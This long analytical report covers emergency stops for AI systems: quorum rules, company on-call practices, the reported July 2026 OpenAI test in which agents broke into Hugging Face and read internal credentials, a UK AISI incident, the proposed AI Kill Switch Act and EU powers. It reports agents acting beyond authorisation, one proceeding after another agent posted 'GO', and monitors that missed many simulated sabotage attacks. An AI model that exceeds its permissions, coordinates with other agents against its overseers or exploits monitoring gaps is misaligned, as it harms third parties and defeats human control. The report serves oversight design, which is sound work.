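Optimism can stop its network quickly without first recovering lost keys. L2BEAT reports that the Optimism Foundation has a deputy who can pause the network without the council's ten signatures. Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements* specifies that the deputy cannot lift a pause. The council can lift it and dismiss a deputy who misuses the power, and any pause expires after six months. L2BEAT recommends separating the power to pause quickly from councils in general, because members who check each order carefully are slow. On Arbitrum, council actions take at least 24 hours on average.

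*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* applies a similar principle to money, delaying the more dangerous action but not the protective one. Ordinary withdrawals have to wait for a time lock, but the owner can immediately move the money into a heavily guarded recovery wallet.

Replacing keys is slower, but regular checks give a group time to do it before it needs a quorum. Council members for Base, another network built on Ethereum, must regularly sign a message to confirm that they control their keys, according to Base's *security council* page. They must also report a suspected loss immediately.

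At the 5% yearly loss rate assumed earlier, a 3-of-5 group that checks its keys every 90 days and takes two weeks to replace a missing one has about a 0.06% chance of missing two or more keys at any given moment. Without checks, that chance reaches 15% after three years.

If A's group had discovered before the emergency that two keys were lost and replaced them, A and B would have needed only one more signature, from either of the two members with new keys. If each of those two independently had a 90% chance of answering in time, the group would have had a 99% chance of stopping the system before the deadline. To measure that 90%, the group would have to call them without warning, including at three in the morning, rather than give them a week to respond.

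## Who can stop an AI system today, and how quickly

The published arrangements for stopping AI systems are very different from the 3-of-5 rule in that example. At OpenAI, staff on call can end an experiment. The European Commission can require a company to withdraw a model, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would let one cabinet secretary order a shutdown. Schemes that would give keyholders cryptographic control over a running model are still proposals.

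Stopping a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can mean that a company ends one experiment, suspends one customer, withdraws the model from everyone or halts its training. A different person may have the authority for each. The strongest systems also run across many computers, so no single switch turns them off, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out.

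### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in a test at OpenAI. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident that also describes its new rules for stopping an experiment.

Under these OpenAI rules, software checks models' actions and the reasoning they write out as they work for signs of deception, sabotage or data theft. The target is to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever is paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

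Current practice favours stopping, because staff need a conclusive finding to let the system continue but only doubt to pause it. If they meet both targets, a pause should come within about an hour after the software detects something.

The rules don't specify whether one responder can end an experiment alone or several have to agree. Round-the-clock paging implies a rota, but the rules list only teams, not posts or deputies. They don't mention rehearsals. OpenAI is adding automated tests of its security controls, but those won't show whether a responder will answer a page.

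When the report came out, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded to a page, and a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. It was also still deciding who has the right to pause, terminate or restart work after an incident.

All of this concerns research inside the company. Withdrawing a model from paying customers is a bigger decision. The closest OpenAI comes to covering it is the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses the risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the board oversees them. The April 2025 version gives final decisions to the chief executive or a designated person of the chief executive's choosing. That allows for a deputy, but the procedure is mainly for deciding whether to release a model, and it does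 not establish who would be available to make an urgent decision overnight.

### Policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, gave decisions about dangerous capabilities to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised procedures for pausing training and restricting access to a model in an emergency, and exercises to practise them. The clause on emergencies did not name anyone to give the order. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, similarly recommended safety drills at least once a year. Plans to hold drills are weaker evidence than drill results, and neither document gives a measured response time.

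Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise leaves release decisions to corporate governance bodies. A committee review before launch, even a thorough one, does not show that anyone is on call to stop the model afterward.

Anthropic also uses AI to monitor other AI systems. According to Axios, this monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people, but the company has concentrated on testing whether the monitors notice sabotage rather than on shutting systems down automatically. Anthropic reported that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. In the underlying test, researchers ran the monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and never caught 20 of them.

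The 50% figure must therefore count an attack as caught if the monitors flagged it in any of the ten trials. They caught the other twelve attacks between one and nine times each, so they succeeded in between 23% and 47% of all trials. Monitors might get only one chance to catch a real attack, and staff need an alert before they can stop a model, however quickly they can act.

Businesses that use agents can also stop them without involving the developer. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets one operator halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that the agents need. Salesforce says the halt holds even if an agent tries to evade it. The operator can stop only that customer's agents, and the model keeps running for everyone else.

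### Approvals that protect model weights

AI companies do use multi-party control to restrict access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that access to weights would require authorisation from two parties.

If two people must approve access to a model's weights and one is missing, nobody gets the weights, which is the safe outcome. A company could keep that rule and still let one engineer stop the model, because staff can switch off the servers that run it without reading or copying its weights.

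Both kinds of approval matter when the company wants to restart. Loading an older or corrected model onto clean servers requires access to stored weights, so a missing approver could prolong an outage after a stop. Companies may still want that access to be restricted. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the research model mainly responsible, and those of closely related models, into restricted storage and began changing the keys.

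### The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's report gives most of the times to the minute.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders take an affected internal service offline |
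| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Last recorded activity against Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and blocks new runs |
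| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one last version from the same family |

The agents had been on the internet for about eleven and a half days, counting from 8 July, before the alert that led to the stop. Responders began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert, which is about 2% of the time since 8 July. By then the break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days, so a faster response on 19 July could not have prevented it.

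The five and a half hours still mattered to OpenAI because agents read 956 secrets from its internal credential store at 14:43. If the thirty-minute rule had been in force and the alert had paged someone at once, the pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours earlier.

The alert arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began the stop at 10:37 local time. The published timeline does not show when anyone first read the alert, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay was spent reaching people, who may have been asleep, and how much was spent investigating. The timeline also does not include the responders' names or positions.

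On 27 June, by contrast, people were available and had the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the on-call staff decided against a stop, like keyholders who are present but decline to sign. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

A stop on 27 June might only have postponed the break-in, though. OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July, fixed the problem it had found and resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again within about a day. Stopping helps only if the operator finds out what went wrong before restarting. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, but a page would have prevented the break-in only if the responders had decided differently than they did in June.

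Stopping the test was also much quicker than stopping the model. OpenAI halted all training and use of the main research model six days after the alert, and took another four days to find and shut down the last related version. It had already reported that all of the model family's workloads were shut down by 23 July, which shows how hard it can be to confirm that a model has fully stopped when copies exist in several places.

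Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, had no way to order the agents stopped. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving a time, and did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own machines but did not know whom to call to have them switched off. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

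### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later that month. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The longest sequence of actions lasted 34.5 hours on the timeline Willison (2026) reproduces in *Incident Report*.

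AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July, and the team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Pinsent Masons reports that later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's summary describes two teams responding and doesn't mention either having to wait for outside approval.

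AISI's stop took an hour and OpenAI's took five and a half, but the two times are not directly comparable. AISI's stop came on Tuesday 28 July, when the people who ran the test were evidently at work. AISI also had only a single set of 122 runs to end, many of them already finished, while OpenAI had to disable a test across a large research network.

Detection took far longer than stopping in both cases. AISI noticed the unauthorised activity more than two days after it began, through general security monitoring not designed to watch the test. It now plans to monitor tests as they run, with software that can block an action immediately. A small team went from alert to halt in an hour on a weekday morning, but we can't infer from this how long the same team would take at night, or how long a large developer would take to withdraw a public model.

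### The AI Kill Switch Act

Neither stop required government permission. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July 2026. The details here come from the text Lieu published, which is dated 13 July.

The secretary of homeland security would give the order through a director who, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), works at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the company would carry it out. Before deciding that an incident justifies an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Neither could veto the order, but an order issued without consulting them would be open to challenge in court, so an unreachable official could cause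 a delay.

The bill sets no deadline for the consultation, the decision or the shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable". Most of the fixed deadlines come afterwards. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

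The slowest step comes first: a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The OpenAI agents' activity lasted 12 days from first internet access to the start of the stop, so all of it could occur before a report was due. The department could act sooner if it learned of the danger some other way, but it would need to know which company was running the model. Hugging Face didn't know which company it was for several days.

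The government could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred. An incident would include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no one died. It would also include harm the developer did not intend that killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million.

The bill does not count incidents during structured testing, which might exclude both July incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and used an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Whether the bill excludes the breach is arguable, because OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it does sell. The bill also defines red-teaming, one form of testing, as taking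 place in a controlled environment, and a court might doubt that a test was still controlled once the agents were inside another company's servers.

Companies covered by the bill would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. They would not have to keep anyone on call, hold drills or complete a shutdown within a set time, although the department could add such requirements in its rules. The bill also addresses the harm from a false stop by requiring the department to consider the risk that a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should have to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier model.

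A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the model, so for the smallest of them, one day's maximum fine would be 4% of the model's annual revenue. But a company would not be in violation if a technical defect caused the failure to comply and the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company whose off switch failed in an emergency could escape a fine by repairing the switch within that time.

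H.R. 9917 is not law. By 19 October it had 12 cosponsors and no recorded votes, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, Broadband Breakfast reports. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses in early January 2027 and a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Powers that governments already have

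Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the EU AI Act, under which it can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model meet its legal obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

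The procedure is designed for regulation, not emergencies. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. Before the Commission imposes a measure, the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can waive this in urgent cases. Article 93 sets no deadline in hours for either side.

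A stop under Article 93 involves two institutions, the Commission and the provider, with the AI Office doing the preparatory work. It is less clear how many people must agree. The Commission has 27 members and decides by majority, so a decision by the full Commission would need 14 votes. In some matters it can also empower one commissioner to act on its behalf, in which case one person could decide.

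A provider that withdraws a model from the European market could still run it elsewhere or for its own research. Withdrawal would have no effect on an internal model like the one chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, because that model was never on the market.

The US government has already interrupted access to a frontier model without a kill switch law. In June 2026 a single department, Commerce, issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call (2026). Like a European withdrawal, though, an export control limits who may use a model, and the developer can keep running it on its own computers.

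| Who can order a stop | Status | People or offices in the chain | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's responders, for an internal experiment | Practice | Three teams; number of approvals not specified | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm |
| Anthropic, under its 2024 policy | Company policy | Two named posts for decisions on dangerous capabilities; none named for an emergency | None in the emergency clause |
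| AISI, for its own tests | Practice | Two teams on 28 July | None stated; took up to an hour |
| A business using MuleSoft's product | Practice | One operator | None stated |
| European Commission, under Article 93 | Law | The Commission and the provider, with preparation by the AI Office | None in hours |
| US Department of Homeland Security, under H.R. 9917 | Bill in committee | One secretary, acting through one director, after consulting two officials; then the company | "As soon as practicable" |

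### An AI that runs under encryption

Two proposals would build keyholders into the system itself. The first, from an online post titled *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, would run an advanced AI entirely on encrypted data. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, and indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works even from someone running it.

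The AI would take in and produce only encrypted text. Each of n custodians would hold one share of the key, and m shares would be needed to send the AI a readable message or read its answer. The custodians would watch the messages for signs of bad behaviour. To stop the AI, they would destroy enough shares to leave fewer than m, so that it could no longer understand or influence the outside world.

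Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three custodians could cut off the AI by destroying their key shares. Refusing to take part would work just as well, because every message needs a quorum, and the custodians could later change their minds. Destroying the shares by mistake would make the AI permanently useless.

The proposal lists its own drawbacks. The AI would need so much computing power that it could not compete with ordinary ones, and every question and answer would have to pass through the custodians. Having people approve each message would make the AI extremely slow, but if software approved messages for them, nobody would be watching unless the software raised an alarm. The AI might also become able to break the encryption.

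One commenter objected that a physical server-room switch with keys held by several people would achieve nearly the same result, and that "the shutdown switch was never the weak part". Others noted that the custodians must read the AI's decrypted output, so it could persuade or deceive them. The proposer agreed that people are the weakest part and described the scheme as a marginal improvement. The scheme's advantage over a switch is that a thief who copied the model could not use it without the key.

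The proposer also wants the custodians to be anonymous so that nobody can threaten them. Anonymity would make it harder to check that they still have their shares or to call them in an emergency.

### Chips that need a licence

The second proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, is for AI chips that run only with a valid operating licence. If the licensing authority stopped issuing licences, the chips would stop working, and any AI that depended on them would lose its computing power. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS says engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to include the mechanism in all such chips.

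Later work has developed some of the engineering. In 2024 James Petrie described a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips through a software update. A chip would shut itself off unless it had an unused licence from a regulator, and could check this offline. In 2025 Petrie and several colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a separate processor, housed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, would monitor the chip's use and enforce rules that could change over time.

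Refusing to renew a chip's licence stops the chip only when the current licence runs out. The average wait would be 15 days with 30-day licences and 12 hours with daily ones, but daily licences would require 30 times as many renewals. Once the chip stops, so does everything running on it, including systems unrelated to the emergency.

The keyholder here is whoever signs the licences. If one regulator signs alone, a thief who steals its signing key can keep a dangerous system running. Requiring several governments to sign would protect against that, but if all of them must sign, any one could shut down the chips by failing to do so.

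## How a missing quorum could delay or prevent an AI emergency stop

As of early December 2026, no public account describes an AI system that kept running because too few keyholders approved a stop. The case for expecting such a failure is inferred from other fields, where absent people, lost keys and broken components have blocked urgent actions. The lack of an AI example is only mildly reassuring, because AI companies have made few emergency stops in public view and the known arrangements rely on staff and officials who do not need cryptographic keys.

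Researchers have begun to build AI controls that require signatures from several people. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes k-of-n signing for decisions about halting AI agents and tests it with three signers. The software refused one signature when the rule required two, and two when it required three. It rejected a forged signature in all 1,000 trials and detected an attempt to count one signer's key twice. It also reports a shortage of signatures differently from an invalid one, so an operator can tell an absent signer from an attack. These tests all concern whether the software blocks decisions that lack valid approval. If the rule governed an emergency stop, the software would be correct to refuse a lone signature, but the agents would keep running while the signer tried to reach the others needed.

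### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The closest real example is the stop that followed the US export controls of June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected partners. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

| Eastern Time, 12 June | Event |
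| --- | --- |
| about noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| 1:00–1:15 p.m. | Officials give the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| by about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written order |
| about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the time users lost access. The wait for Amodei is disputed. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials said they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter, and that the company had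 offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

Even by the officials' account, one man's absence explains little of the ten hours between noon and the loss of access. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether to stop. Anthropic considered the bypass too minor to justify withdrawing the model, so it was like a keyholder who is present but declines to sign.

Another 4 hours and 39 minutes passed between the written order and the loss of access. Public accounts don't show how much of that time was spent on engineering and how much on further talks. The total is still a rare measurement of how long a large developer takes to withdraw a public model once it has no choice. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute needed an hour to end its own test.

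### Three ways to use a quorum

Suppose five people hold keys to an AI service, any three make a quorum, and only two can be reached. If the service runs until three keyholders order a stop, those two can't stop it. If one person can stop it but three must sign to restart it, either of the two can stop it, but they can't restart it. If three must renew the service's permission to run, perhaps once a day, it halts when the current permission expires.

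| What goes wrong | Three must sign to stop | One can stop, three must sign to restart | Three must sign to keep running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three keys are lost | Runs, and nobody can stop it | Stops on order, but can't restart | Halts at expiry, needed or not |
| Four keyholders are asleep | Runs until two more wake | Stops on order; the restart waits | Runs until expiry, then halts |
| Orders can't reach the machines | Runs | Runs | Halts at expiry |
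| The program that carries out orders is broken | Runs | Runs | Halts or runs, depending on the fault |

Losing one key blocks nothing under any of these arrangements, because a 3-of-5 rule requires only three of the five keys. But a key kept only for emergencies can be missing for years before anyone notices, whereas daily renewal reveals a loss quickly if someone records who signed.

Letting one person stop the service removes most of the risk that the stop will be delayed because signers are asleep. It also helps when the telephone network fails, as it did at Rogers, because someone who sees the damage and has a key doesn't need to contact anyone else. It doesn't help if the order can't reach the machines, or if the program that should carry it out no longer exists, as happened to the Parity owners.

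Requiring keyholders to renew the system's permission to run protects against both of those failures but causes needless halts. If each keyholder has a 90% chance of responding to each daily request, a 3-of-5 group will miss about three renewals a year. Hourly renewals would limit a runaway system to an hour but, at the same response rate, would cause about 75 needless halts a year.

The group could reduce that number by requesting signatures before permission is about to expire. If permission lasts 24 hours and keyholders receive a request every eight hours, three requests in a row must fail before the service halts, which would almost never happen if the failures were independent. But a group that wants to stop the service by withholding its signatures would then wait 16 to 24 hours, an average of 20 hours instead of 12. One worried keyholder can't stop the service if three others keep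 renewing permission.

Renewal also depends on how the checking program fails. If it crashes and the machines treat no reply as a refusal, they all stop. If it gets stuck and keeps reporting an expired permission as valid, the service continues to run. The machines must verify the permission themselves rather than rely on the AI's judgment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that doubted whether it was allowed to run code at Hugging Face during the July intrusion and paused. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board.

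OpenAI's thirty-minute rule is a compromise between these arrangements, since the clock starts only when software raises an alarm. The company eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Under such a system, absent staff would cause a needless halt only after a false alarm, rather than whenever a renewal was due. The system would depend entirely on its monitoring, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

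### Fifteen minutes to stop

Suppose that an AI system begins doing damage that becomes irreversible after 15 minutes. Under the earlier exponential model, with a mean of 30 minutes, the chance that any one keyholder signs in time is

$$1 - e^{-15/30} \approx 0.39,$$

and the quorum formula gives the chance that enough of them do.

The risk of false stops is a reason to require more approvals. Suppose each key has a 2% chance per year of being used to approve a false stop, whether by mistake, out of malice, under threat or by a thief. The same formula gives the yearly chance that a false stop gets enough approvals.

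| Rule | Chance that a real stop arrives in time | Yearly chance of a false stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-of-5 | 0.92 | 9.6% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.65 | 0.38% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.31 | 0.008% |
| 9-of-12 | 0.014 | negligible |

A 3-of-5 group would stop the AI too late more than two-thirds of the time, and a 9-of-12 group would almost always be too late. But a 1-of-5 group would cause a false stop about once a decade, compared with roughly once in 13,000 years for a 3-of-5 group.

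That last figure is too optimistic, because people make the same mistakes for the same reasons. If we add a 1% yearly chance of a false alarm that convinces every keyholder, the 3-of-5 risk rises from 0.008% to about 1%, while the 1-of-5 risk rises only from 9.6% to 10.5%. The estimated chance of stopping in time also assumes independence, but a misbehaving system might itself disrupt contact between keyholders. According to OpenAI, the agents in the July incident obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, so nobody designing a stop should assume that each keyholder's availability is independent of the others'.

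Choosing a rule also requires a view of what each error costs. Let e be the yearly chance of a real emergency, s the chance of stopping in time and f the yearly chance of a false stop. If a late stop costs L and a false one costs F, the expected yearly cost is

$$e\,(1-s)\,L + f\,F.$$

With a 5% chance of an emergency each year and a false stop costing $20 million, the three smaller groups compare as follows.

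| Cost of a late stop | 1-of-5 | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $1.93 million | $0.11 million | $0.07 million |
| $100 million | $2.33 million | $1.82 million | $3.47 million |
| $1 billion | $6.0 million | $17.5 million | $34.7 million |

Among these rules, 3-of-5 is cheapest only when a late stop costs less than about $4 million, a fifth of the cost of a false stop. If a late stop costs more than about $140 million, seven times the cost of a false one, one signature should be enough. Both limits would be five times higher if real emergencies came once a century instead of once in twenty years. Nobody has a good estimate of that rate for AI systems, and people who disagree about the right threshold may be disagreeing about the rate.

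Getting keyholders to answer faster can help more than lowering the threshold. If two of the five keyholders are on call and answer in five minutes on average, both will sign within 15 minutes 90% of the time. A 2-of-5 rule then works almost as quickly as 1-of-5 did, with one twenty-fifth of the false-stop risk. This requires the group to pay for an on-call rota and the keyholders on duty to be awake.

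### What factory stop buttons get right

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger a factory machine's emergency stop, so one person can stop the machine without anyone else's agreement. The stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

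This is close to the arrangement in which one person can stop an AI service and three must restart it, although ISO requires only a deliberate reset, not a quorum. The standard also requires designers to let people press the button without first considering the effects, so designers must ensure that the halt itself creates no new hazard.

Halting an AI experiment inside a company for an hour by mistake does far less harm than letting a break-in continue. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks. It describes the wider security work as costly and slow, but the pause delayed its own research.

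A public service is a harder case. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a British MP who said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. Nobody seems to have measured the harm from the shutdown, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many users could switch. But a keyholder who doesn't know whether a hospital has a substitute can't press the button without thinking about the effects. An operator would need to arrange that substitute before copying ISO's rule.

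ISO also forbids an emergency stop from impairing other protective functions, such as fire suppression. Some customers use AI models to find security flaws before attackers do. For them, the model is a protective function, and stopping it leaves their systems more exposed.

The comparison with a factory's emergency stop button is weakest on location. The button is on or near the machine, so whoever presses it has to be in the building, where colleagues can see them, whereas a stop order sent over a network could come from anyone with a stolen key. Having to be physically present gives a factory some of the protection that an AI company would get from a second signature.

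The machine is also in one place, whereas copies of a model may run on thousands of computers, and the operator can miss one, as OpenAI did in July. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. ISO 13850 exempts machines from needing an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk. An openly published model might qualify, because stopping one company's copy would leave the others running.

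The standard allows a machine to slow down in a controlled way instead of stopping at once, and stopping an AI agent can also take time. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a shutdown procedure that first cancels an agent's authority in a central ledger, then waits for each outside service to prove that it has blocked further actions. The cancellation is immediate in the ledger but not across all the services, so an action that the system had already authorised can still take effect. If a quorum forms at minute 14, the shutdown might therefore finish after a 15-minute deadline.

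### The case for a high threshold

People who run financial programs on blockchains have argued for years about whether one signature should be enough to stop a program. In the forum discussion *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, one participant said a teammate wanted any one keyholder to be able to pause a program, but objected that a clever attacker could time a pause to hurt a particular party. This participant preferred requiring two signatures, with two people always on call. Another suggested letting anyone on a list pause the program but requiring two people to resume it. A third came to favour two signatures for the pause as well, because even a brief malicious pause could do damage.

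If any one of five keyholders could stop an AI service, a rival could halt it on the morning of a product launch. Someone using force would need to threaten only one keyholder, and could choose the most vulnerable. MakerDAO, now called Sky, gave up its emergency shutdown module. Elem and Talmon cite it as an example of how such powers are hard to maintain, because they might be triggered maliciously and because unwinding everyone's positions is difficult.

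The grounds for a stop can be disputed, as they were when Fable was withdrawn. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several officials said a document from Amazon about the model was misleading, because OpenAI's best model at the time had the same capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. But according to Nolan, the White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. No public evidence shows that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic, in which it had invested heavily.

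A higher threshold might not have changed the outcome, because several senior people were already involved. Digital Today lists the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff among those at the emergency meeting. If they all relied on the same report, their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Requiring three signatures protects against a mistaken report only if at least one signer checks it independently.

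Other countries have a different reason to want a high threshold. After Fable went offline, the French politician Bruno Retailleau said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. A rule requiring keyholders in several countries to approve a shutdown would make such a cutoff harder. But it would also hinder a quick emergency stop, because the signers would be spread across time zones and legal systems.

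A high threshold makes it easier to block a stop by pressuring keyholders. If a stop needs 9 of 12 keyholders, anyone who can persuade or frighten four of them into withholding approval can keep a harmful system running, whereas if it needs only one of five, they would have to sway all five. Keyholders employed by the company also have a financial reason to withhold approval, since they lose money when the service stops.

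### Making a one-person stop less dangerous

A group can limit what one signature does instead of raising the threshold. The simplest way is to limit how long the stop lasts. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the withdrawal and the lifting of the controls. If one person could stop a service for only 12 hours, a false stop would last one thirty-sixth as long. If its cost fell in proportion, from $20 million to about $560,000, requiring one signature would be the cheapest rule in the earlier example whenever a late stop cost more than about $4 million. If disruption is a single shock, as Elem and Talmon assume, a shorter stop would save almost nothing. The true saving is probably between the two.

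Automatic expiry conflicts with ISO 13850, though, which requires a machine to stay stopped until a person resets it. If nobody extends a genuine stop, a dangerous system restarts by itself. Twelve hours should be long enough for the other keyholders to wake up and respond, but perhaps not over a holiday. If a system could do irreversible harm in 15 minutes, it seems safer to keep it stopped until a quorum agrees to restart it, even at the risk of a long unnecessary stop. Expiry suits services that many people need and that would do damage slowly.

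Extensions can also become a habit. Elem and Talmon point to Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. Requiring more signatures for each extension than for the last would make this less likely and stop one keyholder from pressing the button again every 12 hours.

A stop can also be limited to one agent, one customer or one type of task. In Elem and Talmon's data on blockchain thefts, narrow interventions contained the damage about as well as broad ones. But the operator has to build the narrow option beforehand. The June order barred only foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

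Later review is the least burdensome of these limits. A keyholder who has to explain every stop to colleagues, and can lose the key for misusing it, has a good reason not to act on a personal grudge. Review won't deter a thief with a stolen key, and it can discourage keyholders from making justified stops. The managers on the platforms near Piper Alpha hesitated to stop production even though they had the authority to do so. A review should therefore accept honest false alarms and concentrate on whether the keyholder acted in good faith on the evidence available.

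### What to check before an emergency

Almost every failure described here would have shown up in a suitable test. The most useful test is an unannounced drill at random hours, including nights and public holidays. It should time the group from the first call to the last required signature. A group that wants to be 95% confident that it meets its deadline at least nine times in ten needs 29 successful drills in a row, which would take almost two and a half years at one drill a month. A single failed drill gives useful information much sooner, especially if the group records who was missing and why.

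In the drill, keyholders should sign a fresh, harmless message with the real key, not just answer the phone. This would have exposed both Prime Trust's missing steel plates and the key on the old laptop. Every keyholder should sign, even after the quorum is complete. Otherwise, if the same three people always respond first, the drill will not reveal that the other two keys are lost.

The group also needs at least two ways to reach each person that run on different companies' networks and use different login systems. One drill a year could begin by switching off the usual channel. If the AI system can read or send messages on the company's chat service, the backup should be a channel it can't access.

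Each keyholder needs a named deputy who already has the authority to act and their own working key. Anthropic reportedly offered other senior leaders in Amodei's place, but a substitute helps little if the caller doesn't know whether that person can decide. For the same reason, keyholders should agree beforehand on what evidence justifies a stop. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had answered the alert, so a better telephone list would not have helped.

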